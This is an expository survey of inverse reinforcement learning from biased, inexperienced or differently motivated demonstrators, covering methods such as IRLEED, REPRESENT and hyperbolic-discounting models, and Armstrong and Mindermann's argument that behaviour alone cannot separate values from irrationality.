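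Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown, and suggest starting with loose values and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. This requires an independent way to recognise good performance. The scale of the rewards also makes the limits harder to guess. Rewards sum to one over all 2,000 state-action pairs in the portal grid, so a limit of 0.1 doesn't mean that a demonstrator achieves 90% of the possible return.

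Comparisons between demonstrators can help. If the observer also knows that Anna does better than Clara by at least 0.2, no nearly flat reward fits, and Clara can't be optimal. The constraints then contradict each other, which reveals the false declaration. Kim and colleagues offer another optional constraint that makes untried actions worse by a fixed margin. This removes many unwanted rewards, but it would also penalize using the new door in the corridor.

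In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) estimate people's expertise from their demonstrations instead of asking for it. Their method, IRLEED, assumes that person i acts on the reward r + bᵢ, where r is the shared reward and bᵢ is that person's deviation from it. It also assumes that the person chooses actions by the exponential formula with reliability βᵢ. The algorithm adjusts each bᵢ until the model reproduces that person's behaviour, and gives people with a higher βᵢ more influence on r.

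In a simulated gridworld with five demonstrators, IRLEED's policies outperformed those of maximum entropy IRL by an average of 30.3% across 121 combinations of reliability and deviation. The deviations were random and averaged zero, which makes them easier to separate from the shared reward than a mistake everyone makes. On two Atari games, with data from a trained agent and human players, IRLEED scored 17% higher than the algorithm it builds on. The human recordings had different colours and frame rates from the simulated games, so the individual terms may partly reflect differences in recording rather than the players' expertise.

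Beliaev and Pedarsani can't guarantee that IRLEED finds the true reward, because other combinations of r and bᵢ fit the data equally well. For instance, r could be zero, with each person's entire reward in her own bᵢ. They discourage this by penalising large deviations, which amounts to assuming that people mostly want the same thing.

### People who want different things

Kim and colleagues make a stronger version of the same assumption, since a single reward has to satisfy every constraint. Clara may be a perfectly competent commuter who enjoys the sea crossing. An ε of 0 would then be accurate for her own reward but still lead the learner to choose the ferry for everyone else.

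Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, allow for differences in both skill and aims. Their method, REPRESENT, models the reward behind each strategy as

Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢR̃ᵢ,

where R₀ is a task reward that everyone shares, R̃ᵢ is specific to the strategy and αᵢ sets its weight. Like D-REX, it adds noise to learned policies, and it then fits R₀ and all the R̃ᵢ together to curves of performance against noise. One penalty keeps the strategy rewards small, and another term in the loss encourages each strategy's reward to distinguish its own demonstrations from the others.

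On the simulated robot Hopper, the correlation between R₀ and the true reward was 0.95. An earlier method based on the same noise curves reached 0.93 and 0.92 when trained on each of two strategies separately, but only 0.58 on the pooled data. Mixing demonstrators with different strategies can therefore hurt more than the extra data helps. Policies trained on R₀ also beat the average demonstration on all three simulated robots. In a small test, people demonstrated moving a kettle by pushing either its body or its handle, and a policy trained on R₀ for a simulated arm again did better than the demonstrations.

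These results depend on knowing which strategy each demonstration used, and Xue and colleagues tried only two or three strategies at a time. For the three robots, they also generated the demonstrations by adding a strategy reward to the task reward, so the data matched the method's main assumption.

*CoMI-IRL* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) groups similar trajectories and then learns a separate reward for each group. It doesn't need strategy labels or the number of different aims, but it assumes that every trajectory is optimal for its own aim. The algorithm found the correct six groups in a task where a robot arm pushes an object. But when an arm had to reach for one of six targets, the algorithm found twelve groups and learned twelve rewards, because the arm could reach each target with its elbow up or down.

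This is useful for choosing how the robot holds its elbow but misleading as an inference about aims, because the elbow position may have been an accident of training. The resulting policies earned about 95% of the experts' reward. Mone and colleagues leave for future work the problem of connecting groups that pursue the same task. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) goes further and lets a person's aim change at every step. This suits someone who does several errands in one trip, but the model can also explain a wrong turn as a brief change of mind.

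Differences in aims and in skill can produce identical behaviour. Suppose several cooks make their own lunch, and most of them value salty soup 1 unit more than mild soup. Another cook makes hers mild four times out of five. With β = 1, her choices imply that she values mild soup 1.39 units more than salty soup, a difference of 2.39 from the others. She may simply like mild soup, or she may have the same taste as the others but wrongly believe that her salt is unusually strong.

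If she likes mild soup, a helper that adds salt lowers her reward by 1.39 per bowl, and if she is mistaken about the salt, a helper that leaves the soup mild lowers it by 1. Watching more lunches would measure the 2.39 more precisely but would not show which explanation is right. IRLEED and REPRESENT would both model her as a shared reward plus an individual term, but IRLEED removes that term as an error, whereas REPRESENT can keep it as a preference.

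## Demonstrators with systematic biases

Suppose a cook wants 5 grams of salt in each pot of soup, and an observer estimates this preference by averaging the amounts she uses. If her only problem is an unsteady hand, which varies the amount by about a gram from pot to pot, the average of 100 pots will usually be within 0.2 grams of 5. If she also believes her salt is 25% stronger than it is, she aims for 4 grams every time, and the average will usually be within 0.2 grams of 4. Another 900 pots would usually bring the estimate even closer to 4 grams, although she wants 5.

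A learner that assumes noisy rationality will mistake a consistent error for a preference. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can correctly predict that she will smoke tomorrow and still be wrong about what she values. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work, as people tend to do. But an observer who assumes noisy rationality can't distinguish her from a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

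If the observer knows that people underestimate how long things take, the behavioural model can include that bias.

### Doughnuts on the way to the café

Evans and colleagues model two kinds of systematic error, inconsistent discounting and false beliefs. With an ordinary discount factor γ, each extra step of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion, so a person who prefers the later of two rewards from a distance still prefers it up close. Hyperbolic discounting divides a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. Each extra step of delay then shrinks a nearby reward by a larger proportion than a distant one, so a person who prefers the later reward from a distance may switch to the earlier one as it gets closer.

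Their example is a simulated neighbourhood with a vegetarian café and two identical doughnut shops. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 and a meal at the café is worth 10.

| Destination | Steps from the start | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 8 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| Farther doughnut shop | 9 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Café, passing the farther doughnut shop | 11 | 10/12 = 0.83 |
| Café, by a longer route | 13 | 10/14 = 0.71 |

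At first, the short route to the café looks best. But when the walker is one step from the farther doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth 6/2 = 3 and the café, still three steps away, is worth only 10/4 = 2.5. A naive discounter assumes that she will weigh her options later as she does now, so she takes the short route and ends up eating a doughnut. A sophisticated discounter knows that she would give in on the short route and get only a doughnut, worth 0.60 to her at the start, so she takes the longer route to the café.

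Someone who only wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer shop, so the naive walk is evidence that the walker also wanted something else. With these numbers, a naive discounter ends up at the farther shop only if the café is worth between 8 and 12. Below 8 she would have chosen the nearer shop from the start, and above 12 she would have walked past the farther shop to the café.

An observer doesn't know k, or whether the walker is naive, so Evans and colleagues jointly infer her rewards, her beliefs about which places are open, her discount rate, her reliability, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or free of this bias. For each combination on a grid, the algorithm computes the probability of the observed walk and applies Bayes' theorem. This is Bayesian IRL with more unknowns, and it often yields several competing explanations. Someone who took the longer route to the café may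 have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop on that route without knowing it was closed. Someone at the farther doughnut shop may have thought the nearer one was closed.

A model that includes inconsistent discounting can infer from several walks that a person prefers the option she chose less often. In one simulated case, she ate doughnuts twice and took the longer route to the café once. A model without inconsistent discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the walk to the café as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café.

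Evans and colleagues had no data from real walkers, but they asked people to interpret the same drawings. In one experiment, 120 people saw evidence that the walker preferred the café, then gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 71 people without this evidence wrote their own explanations, and the three most common types matched the three that the model rated highest. False beliefs and ordinary preferences came ahead of temptation. In a third, 50 people judged the three walks, and 54% (±7 points) inferred a preference for the café. This is close to the model's 0.59 but also consistent with an even split.

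These results suggest that the model interprets behaviour roughly as people do. They can't show that either interpretation is correct, because the walkers were drawings with no preferences to recover. Evans and colleagues want future work to find a better standard than human judgement.

Knowing that someone discounts hyperbolically doesn't remove all the ambiguity about her reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) characterise how much remains in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Attention is another source of systematic error. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who plan as if the objects they ignore weren't there. A driver who tends to ignore ice risks sliding into parked cars she doesn't want to hit. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000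 such drivers with a known reward and inferred their biases. A tendency to ignore traffic cones was easier to detect than a tendency to ignore parked cars, because the penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers usually paid attention to parked cars despite their bias.

### What a known bias can reveal

Biases sound like an obstacle to inference, but Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that some of them help. They start from the Bellman update, the formula that a planner applies repeatedly to work out the value of each state:

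V(s) ← maxₐ E[r + γV(s′)].

Changing one part of the formula at a time produces a range of simulated biases.

| Part of the formula | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Better actions are only more likely | Noisy rationality |
| Probabilities behind E | Chance events seem more or less predictable than they are | Illusion of control, or its opposite |
| Probabilities behind E | Good or bad outcomes seem too likely | Optimism or pessimism |
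| Reward r | Losses and gains have distorted sizes | Prospect bias |
| Sum of rewards | The best moment matters instead of the total | Neglect of duration |
| Discounting | Later rewards count for too little or not at all | Short-sightedness, hyperbolic discounting |

An observer who knew the exact bias then inferred the reward from simulated behaviour, in random problems with ten states and 64 candidate rewards. With 30 observed steps, every type of bias except prospect bias had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than optimal behaviour did. Optimism helped most. But many other settings made inference harder. The comparison used the best setting of each type, so it doesn't show how much a typical bias reveals.

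An observer learns about a person's reward function only if the person would have behaved differently under another one. One test environment was a five-by-five gridworld with a hole and two rewards. An optimal agent detours around the hole to a reward of 4, whether the other reward is 1 or 0. A short-sighted agent that plans five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is 1 but not if it is 0, so an observer can learn something about the smaller reward from this agent that they couldn't learn from the optimal one.

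Chan and colleagues use mutual information to measure how much a person's behaviour reveals about their reward. It is the observer's uncertainty about the reward before seeing the behaviour minus the average uncertainty afterwards. With four equally likely rewards, the initial uncertainty is ln 4 = 1.39 nats. If the person acts the same way under all four, the observer learns nothing. If two of the rewards lead to one behaviour and the other two lead to another, the remaining uncertainty is ln 2 = 0.69 nats, so the observer has learned 0.69 nats.

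The figures were similar for a simulated driver merging into traffic, who had one of four rewards and planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. The information figures below come from Bayesian IRL, and the other two columns come from a different IRL algorithm.

| Steps planned ahead | Information gained, out of 1.39 | Similarity of learned and true weights | Normalised return from the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
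| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under every reward. The more short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but this is not ideal in a real car if demonstrators have to leave the road to show that they like speed.

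This benefit depends on knowing the bias. When the observer treated the biased agents as noisily rational, its inferences could be worse than the prior alone. In the gridworld, an agent that plans at most four steps ahead can see the bottom reward but not the top one, so it goes to the bottom. A noisily rational agent would do this only if the bottom reward was not much smaller than the top one. The observer therefore concludes that the two are similar, even if the top reward is far larger.

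Chan and colleagues score these inferences by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true reward. With two equally likely rewards, an observer who learns nothing has a loss of 0.69, while one who becomes 99% sure of the wrong reward has a loss of 4.61.

Even an imperfect model of the bias helped. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. So did an observer who confused two forms of short-sightedness, steep discounting and a limited planning horizon.

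All of these demonstrators were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that experimenters can't choose which biases a real person has, and that they have no independent way to learn her true reward. If they inferred it from her actions or her own reports, a mistaken assumption about her biases could distort the inferred reward they were using to check the method.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

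A person's early mistakes may also come from inexperience. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) extends Bayesian IRL to demonstrators who are still learning. The demonstrator starts without knowing how good each action is, updates her estimates after every attempt, and chooses actions by the exponential formula. For each candidate reward, the observer simulates these updates and checks how well the resulting estimates predict her next choices.

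For example, a person faces two unmarked levers, one of which usually gives an apple and the other a banana. Her first choice doesn't show which fruit she prefers. But if she gets a banana and then tends to try the other lever, she probably prefers apples. This inference works even if both levers actually give each fruit half the time. An experienced person would know those odds and have no reason to favour either lever, so her choices wouldn't reveal her preference.

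Giles and Chan also simulated learners in a gridworld with 25 equally likely rewards. When choices were noisy (β = 2), learners revealed more about their reward than noisily rational experts did, but when choices were less noisy (β = 10), the experts revealed more. An observer who mistook a learner for an expert gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%, even after 181 attempts. The early attempts misled this observer most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. Observers who knew that the demonstrator was learning usually did well, even if they were wrong about some details of her learning method.

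Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove more general results about two types of learner. One is the no-regret learner, whose average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. If the learner faces the same choice repeatedly, an observer who always treats the learner's latest choice as the best one will have a total loss at most 1 higher than the learner's. But no algorithm can guarantee accurate estimates of the rewards. For example, once a film lover has settled on thrillers, her choices no longer show whether she likes comedies nearly as much or much less.

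The other type of learner keeps choosing by the exponential formula as her estimates approach the true rewards. If she still watches a comedy one evening in four, that frequency indicates how much she likes comedies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows β and the sum of the rewards can recover the rewards from such frequencies, with an average error that shrinks towards zero. These theorems are about idealised learners rather than people.

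Some learners never correct their mistakes because they misperceive the results. Suppose a diner has a good meal at a restaurant 40% of the time but remembers half of the bad meals as good. She will choose restaurants exactly as an unbiased diner would if 70% of the meals there were good. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li et al., 2026) proves that nobody can detect this kind of bias from choices alone.

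They also study confirmation bias, modelled as a tendency to dismiss bad results more often as confidence grows. An observer can detect it by arranging a run of bad results for one option and seeing whether the person sticks with it, since an unbiased person would give up. The proof assumes that the person learns by a particular algorithm. In practice, few people would want an assistant to arrange bad experiences, such as bad dinners, to test them.

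### Learning the bias from data

The methods described so far require someone to specify the bias or the way the person learns. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias instead. They represent a person as a planner, a function that turns an environment and a reward into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved in 2018 that learning the planner and the reward together is impossible without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and add one of two other assumptions.

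Their first algorithm assumes that the observer knows the person's reward in some tasks:

1. Use those tasks to train a neural network that predicts the person's policy from the environment and the reward.
2. In a new task, keep the network fixed and adjust a guessed reward until the predicted policy matches the person's.

Their second algorithm needs no known rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal:

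1. Simulate optimal agents in random tasks and train the network to imitate them.
2. Use this network to make an initial guess at the person's rewards.
3. Adjust the network and the rewards together to fit her behaviour more closely.

Starting from an optimal planner discourages perverse explanations, such as a person who skilfully avoids everything she wants.

Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 gridworlds. They provided 8,000 demonstrations and gave the first algorithm the rewards behind 7,000 of them. The table gives the true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The first four methods use the neural network, and the last uses an exact planner that suits an optimal demonstrator.

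| Demonstrator | Network, assumes optimality | Network, assumes noisy rationality | First algorithm | Second algorithm | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Naive discounter with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Overconfident with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
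| Average of all 12 demonstrators | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Learning the bias beat both fixed assumptions on average, but the neural network was an imprecise planner. When the demonstrator was a naive discounter without noise, the exact planner did better than either learning algorithm, even though it ignored the bias. Shah and colleagues conclude that the harm from using a network outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their averages favour learning more than this conclusion suggests, because the exact planner failed with most noisy demonstrators. The experiments didn't include an exact planner designed for noise, which would have been a fairer comparison.

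An algorithm can predict a demonstrator's actions better while inferring a much less useful reward. When Shah and colleagues left out the initial training on optimal agents, the second algorithm predicted an optimal demonstrator's actions in new gridworlds 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the full version. But the rewards it inferred yielded only 2.6% of the maximum reward, compared with 88.5% for the full version.

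### From behaviour straight to reward

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) drops the planner and trains a neural network on examples of behaviour labelled with the rewards behind it. One part of the network condenses a set of trajectories into a description of the task. The other part uses this description to predict the reward of a given state. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and labelled rewards.

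The network can learn from behaviour that is a poor attempt at the task. If people reliably point to the left of what they want, it can learn to predict a target to the right of where they point. If people who want different things behave the same way, the network learns the average of their labels. For example, suppose 70 of every 100 daily smokers in the training data have a label of −1 for smoking, because they want to quit, and 30 have a label of 1. The prediction that minimises squared error for a new daily smoker is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

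Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the predictions converge to the average reward given the behaviour, and that a policy optimised for those predictions has the highest expected return. The second result generalises Ramachandran and Amir's result about planning with the posterior mean. The proof assumes that the network can represent the correct answer, that training finds it, that the labelled states cover the whole environment, and that the training examples come from the same distribution as later cases. The prediction can still be wrong for an individual, such as a smoker who enjoys smoking but would get a prediction of −0.4.

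The experiments used a simulated robot arm and scripted demonstrations. In one task, the robot had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrations showed only a hand reaching towards the goal. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means reaching the goal immediately, policies trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the true reward and about 0 for three standard imitation methods. In a simpler reaching task, the demonstrator drew a circle around the wrong place, and the method still scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 for the true reward. The imitation methods had no labelled rewards to learn from, so the comparisons with them mainly show how much the labels help.

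Good results also required many labels. The 0.93 score came from 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each, the score fell to 0.50 for reaching and 0.02 for carrying an object. If the labels didn't cover states that a policy might explore, the network could mistakenly assign those states high rewards, which the policy could then exploit.

When the demonstrators are people, reward labels are hard to obtain. Researchers could assign goals with known rewards, such as points in a game, and compute the reward of any state automatically, but they would then learn how people pursue goals that somebody else chose. A person who plans carefully in a game may still put off her tax return for months, and the optimality result doesn't cover a system that is trained on behaviour in games and then applied to behaviour like this.

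Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that for more complex goals, people could label behaviour from ordinary life, or software could estimate rewards from speech and facial expressions. Such labels would themselves be behaviour that needs interpreting. A smoker may say in the morning that she wants to quit and in the evening that she enjoys smoking, and someone has to decide which statement counts. A network trained on people's statements about what they want would reproduce any biases in those statements.

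### Evidence from people

Real people also differ from the simulated ones in these experiments. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated trajectories instead of demonstrating a task. They often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns, which simulated raters did not do. The study is small, and the differences may reflect both errors and real preferences that the official reward left out.

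Biases also affect the human comparisons that developers use to train language models. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying the assumed reliability for each response. If a scenario tends to mislead people, using a single low reliability value for it would also discount the answers of those who avoided the mistake.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of behaviour, using recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. Its model has a single reward shared by several policies. Each policy adds up that reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. Another network sets how much weight each policy gets in each situation, so the model can represent the same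 person planning two steps ahead at one moment and ten at another.

On held-out scenarios, the model predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers', compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes full foresight. The inferred planning depths also correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and impulsivity, which suggests that the depths reflect real differences in how people plan.

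These figures measure prediction, and Shah and colleagues' simulations show that a model can predict behavior better while inferring a much worse reward. Kim, Jeong and colleagues also report that their learned reward was consistent with the one from the standard method. In these tasks, allowing for limited foresight described people's actions better without greatly changing the inferred reward.

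## The argument that behaviour alone cannot separate values from irrationality

Shah and colleagues could learn a person's biases only if they knew the rewards for some tasks or assumed she was close to optimal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017; presented at NeurIPS 2018) shows that every method needs some information or assumption beyond the observed behaviour.

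Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an observer who knows the environment perfectly and knows what a person would do in every situation. Even with this complete data, the observer can't work out what the person wants without assuming something about how she turns her wants into actions. They also argue that assuming simpler explanations are better is not enough.

### Planners and decompositions

In their terminology, a planner is a function p that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It covers everything that turns what an agent wants into what it does, including foresight, bad habits and false beliefs. Perfect optimisation and naive hyperbolic discounting are both planners. A decomposition of a policy π is a pair of a planner p and a reward function R for which p(R) = π.

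Suppose a woman on a diet eats salad at lunch and cake in the evening every day. The obvious explanation is that she wants salad at both meals but gives in to temptation in the evening. Under this explanation, her reward is 1 for salad and −1 for cake, and her planner picks the better option at lunch and the worse one in the evening.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function can be part of a decomposition of any policy. The one-line proof pairs the reward with a planner that returns the policy whatever reward it receives. For example, the dieter might want only to swim the English Channel and have a planner that turns this desire into eating salad at lunch and cake in the evening. This explanation is absurd, but it is consistent with everything she does.

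The same problem appears in Bayesian terms. The probability of her behaviour under a reward is a sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p).

A person's behaviour is evidence about the reward function R only once the observer has chosen P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Ramachandran and Amir assign all the probability to one planner, while Evans and colleagues spread it over a small family of planners. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from facts alone.

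### At least half the maximum regret

The theorem matters more because no policy, however cautious, does tolerably well under every reward. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues published in 2017. For any policy a helper might follow, there is a reward under which the policy's regret is at least half of the largest regret possible in that environment.

To see why, compare a reward R with its negation −R. The policy that is best under one is worst under the other, so the regrets of any policy π under the two rewards have a fixed sum:

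(max V_R − V_R^π) + (V_R^π − min V_R) = max V_R − min V_R.

V_R^π is the return of π under R, and the maximum and minimum are over all policies. At least one of the two regrets must be at least half of this sum. Choosing the R with the widest gap between the best and worst returns completes the proof.

If a helper chooses both of the dieter's meals and every reward lies between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 4. Serving salad twice has a regret of 4 if she wants cake twice, and every other fixed menu has the same regret under some reward. Tossing a coin at each meal lowers the worst-case expected regret to 2, and by the theorem no strategy can do better. Even a helper that has watched her all her life therefore cannot guarantee a lower expected regret than coin tosses do, unless it assumes something about her planner.

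### Why more environments don't help

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Amin and Singh, shows that an observer who watches an optimal agent in enough different environments can work out her reward, apart from a harmless ambiguity about its scale. But this works only if the observer knows that she acts optimally. If the observer doesn't know how she plans, adding a new door to a corridor may not reveal her reward, because she may walk past it out of habit, whatever she wants.

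Watching the dieter in more restaurants has the same limitation. The observer must then explain a policy that covers more situations, but there is still a planner that produces that policy regardless of what she wants.

### Three degenerate explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann give three explanations that fit any policy perfectly but are no use as accounts of what someone values. The first pairs a reward of zero with an indifferent planner, which returns the observed policy whatever the reward. The second pairs a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The third negates both parts of the second, pairing an anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

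The same double negation applies to the reasonable explanation. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats a reward R as p would treat −R. The pair (−p, −R) gives the same policy as (p, R).

| Explanation | What the dieter wants | How she chooses | What a helper would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Salad at both meals | Well at lunch, badly in the evening | Salad, then salad |
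| Indifferent | Nothing | Salad, then cake, whatever she wants | Anything |
| Greedy | Whatever she does | Highest immediate reward | Salad, then cake |
| Anti-greedy | Anything but what she does | Lowest immediate reward | Cake, then salad |
| Reasonable, negated | Cake at both meals | Badly at lunch, well in the evening | Cake, then cake |

All five explanations predict the same meals, so no further observation can separate them, but they lead to very different kinds of help. If the reasonable explanation is true, acting on the greedy or anti-greedy reward has a regret of 2 per day, and acting on the negated reward has a regret of 4, the worst possible.

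### Whether simplicity excludes them

Results like this are common in machine learning, where researchers call them no-free-lunch theorems. Researchers usually get around them with a prior that favours simple explanations, a version of Occam's razor. The indifferent and greedy explanations look contrived, so one might expect such a prior to reject them.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward. They then show that the degenerate explanations are almost as simple as any explanation can be:

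1. Take the shortest program that outputs any planner and reward compatible with the person's policy.
2. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. The program now outputs the policy.
3. Add an instruction that turns the policy into a degenerate explanation. For the indifferent planner, this is "return this policy whatever the reward", with a reward of zero. For the greedy planner, it is "give 1 for what this policy does and 0 for anything else", with a search for the highest immediate reward. The anti-greedy version needs two extra minus signs.

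If the added instructions take at most c bits, each degenerate explanation is at most c bits longer than the simplest explanation. The reasonable explanation and its negation also have similar complexity, because they differ by only two minus signs.

Both results depend on the programming language. Finding the highest-scoring action takes a short loop in most languages, but someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the reasonable explanation and every other explanation needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove the results for any language in which the added operations take at most c bits. They call a language reasonable if c seems intuitively low, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what a reasonable language is.

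Even in a reasonable language, a small difference in length can matter a great deal, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. If the reasonable explanation were the simplest and the greedy explanation were 100 bits longer, the prior would favour the reasonable one by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the reasonable explanation to be clearly more complex than the degenerate ones to conclude that simplicity leads to a degenerate answer. They state this as a conjecture and support it with informal arguments.

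Part of the argument is that human irrationality has many details. In one experiment, irrelevant information, the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable explanation of a person must specify how strong this anchoring effect is for her and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and must do the same for every other bias in every situation. The degenerate explanations contain no such details, because under each of them she is either never wrong or always wrong in the same way.

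Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that these details aren't in the policy. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and people within one culture disagree about which choices are rational. Some participants in a 1974 study changed their minds about this when they heard an argument for the other side. A reasonable explanation would therefore include information about whoever judged it reasonable. They also point out that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for inferring someone's preferences from their behaviour.

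These arguments make it plausible that a reasonable explanation is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest program for the person's behaviour, which may itself be very long. If her brain represents goals and then plans to achieve them, that program may well contain the goals and the planning. The reasonable explanation would then be the simplest one, and steps 2 and 3 would only add to it.

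The conjecture is more convincing if brains don't work this way. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano describes human decisions as the product of many interacting processes that evolved to promote reproduction. A short program for such a system might not divide into a reward and a planner. He thinks that if a principled method did find a single thing the brain optimises, it would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their values.

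| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward fits any policy | Proved |
| Every policy has at least half the maximum regret under some reward | Proved |
| The degenerate explanations are close to the simplest | Proved for languages in which the added operations are short |
| The reasonable explanation and its negation are similarly complex | Proved for the same languages |
| The reasonable explanation is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones | Conjectured |

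The negated explanation is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Its length differs from that of the reasonable explanation by a few bits at most, and which is shorter may depend only on how the language encodes "maximise" and "minimise". Such a difference is no basis for deciding whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it.

Other measures of simplicity don't clearly do better. A speed prior also penalises explanations that take a long time to run, but the indifferent explanation runs about as fast as the policy, and so do the other two if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Requiring only the reward to be simple favours the reward of zero, and requiring only the planner to be simple favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a mixture could still pass, such as one that treats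 a dieter as indifferent at lunch and greedy in the evening.

Simplicity is still a good guide in other sciences, even though similar tricks are possible there. A physicist could explain everything that ever happens with a "law" that lists all the events in order. Mistaking such a list for a law wouldn't matter much for predicting events, provided the list was right. All five explanations of the dieter's behaviour are also right about the events. But the helper acts only on the reward half of the explanation, so it matters how the explanation separates what the dieter wants from how the dieter plans.

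### Assumptions that people share

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the result when discussing why safe reward functions are hard to design. Armstrong and Mindermann are more hopeful and call the result "no reason for despair". The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, yet people constantly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and these judgements often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

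Anything the dieter says about her eating is also something she does, so it is part of the policy. Most people would call the cake her mistake, not the salad, especially if she has joined a slimming club and tells her friends every morning that she regrets the night before. The greedy explanation fits these actions too, by giving her a reward of 1 for saying that she regrets the cake. Her words become evidence about her values only if the observer assumes, for example, that people usually regret their mistakes.

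Noisy rationality makes the normative assumption that people are more likely to choose better actions. This rules out the indifferent and anti-greedy planners, but it can also rule out the reasonable explanation. Suppose the dieter chooses salad over cake at four lunches out of five, and cake over salad on four evenings out of five. With β = 1, a noisily rational model gives salad a reward 1.39 higher than cake at lunch and 1.39 lower in the evening. This is close to the greedy explanation, and a helper that acts on it will serve cake every evening. If the reward can depend only on the food and not on the time of day, the lunch and evening choices cancel out and the model gives salad and cake equal reward, which implies that she doesn't care which she eats.

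Assuming full rationality can have stranger results. In the discussion of *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Armstrong imagines someone who says at gunpoint that she is perfectly happy. A sensible model of people would imply that she is lying, but one that treats her as always rational and truthful would imply that she likes being threatened with a gun.

A reader of Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* proposes a weaker assumption, that practice makes people better at getting what they want. For example, a small child choosing between a cupcake and a cricket at first puts the cricket in her mouth and cries, but by the fiftieth time she reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. The change suggests that she prefers the cupcake, even if her early choices were uninformative. Giles and Chan's model of people who are still learning relies on a similar idea.

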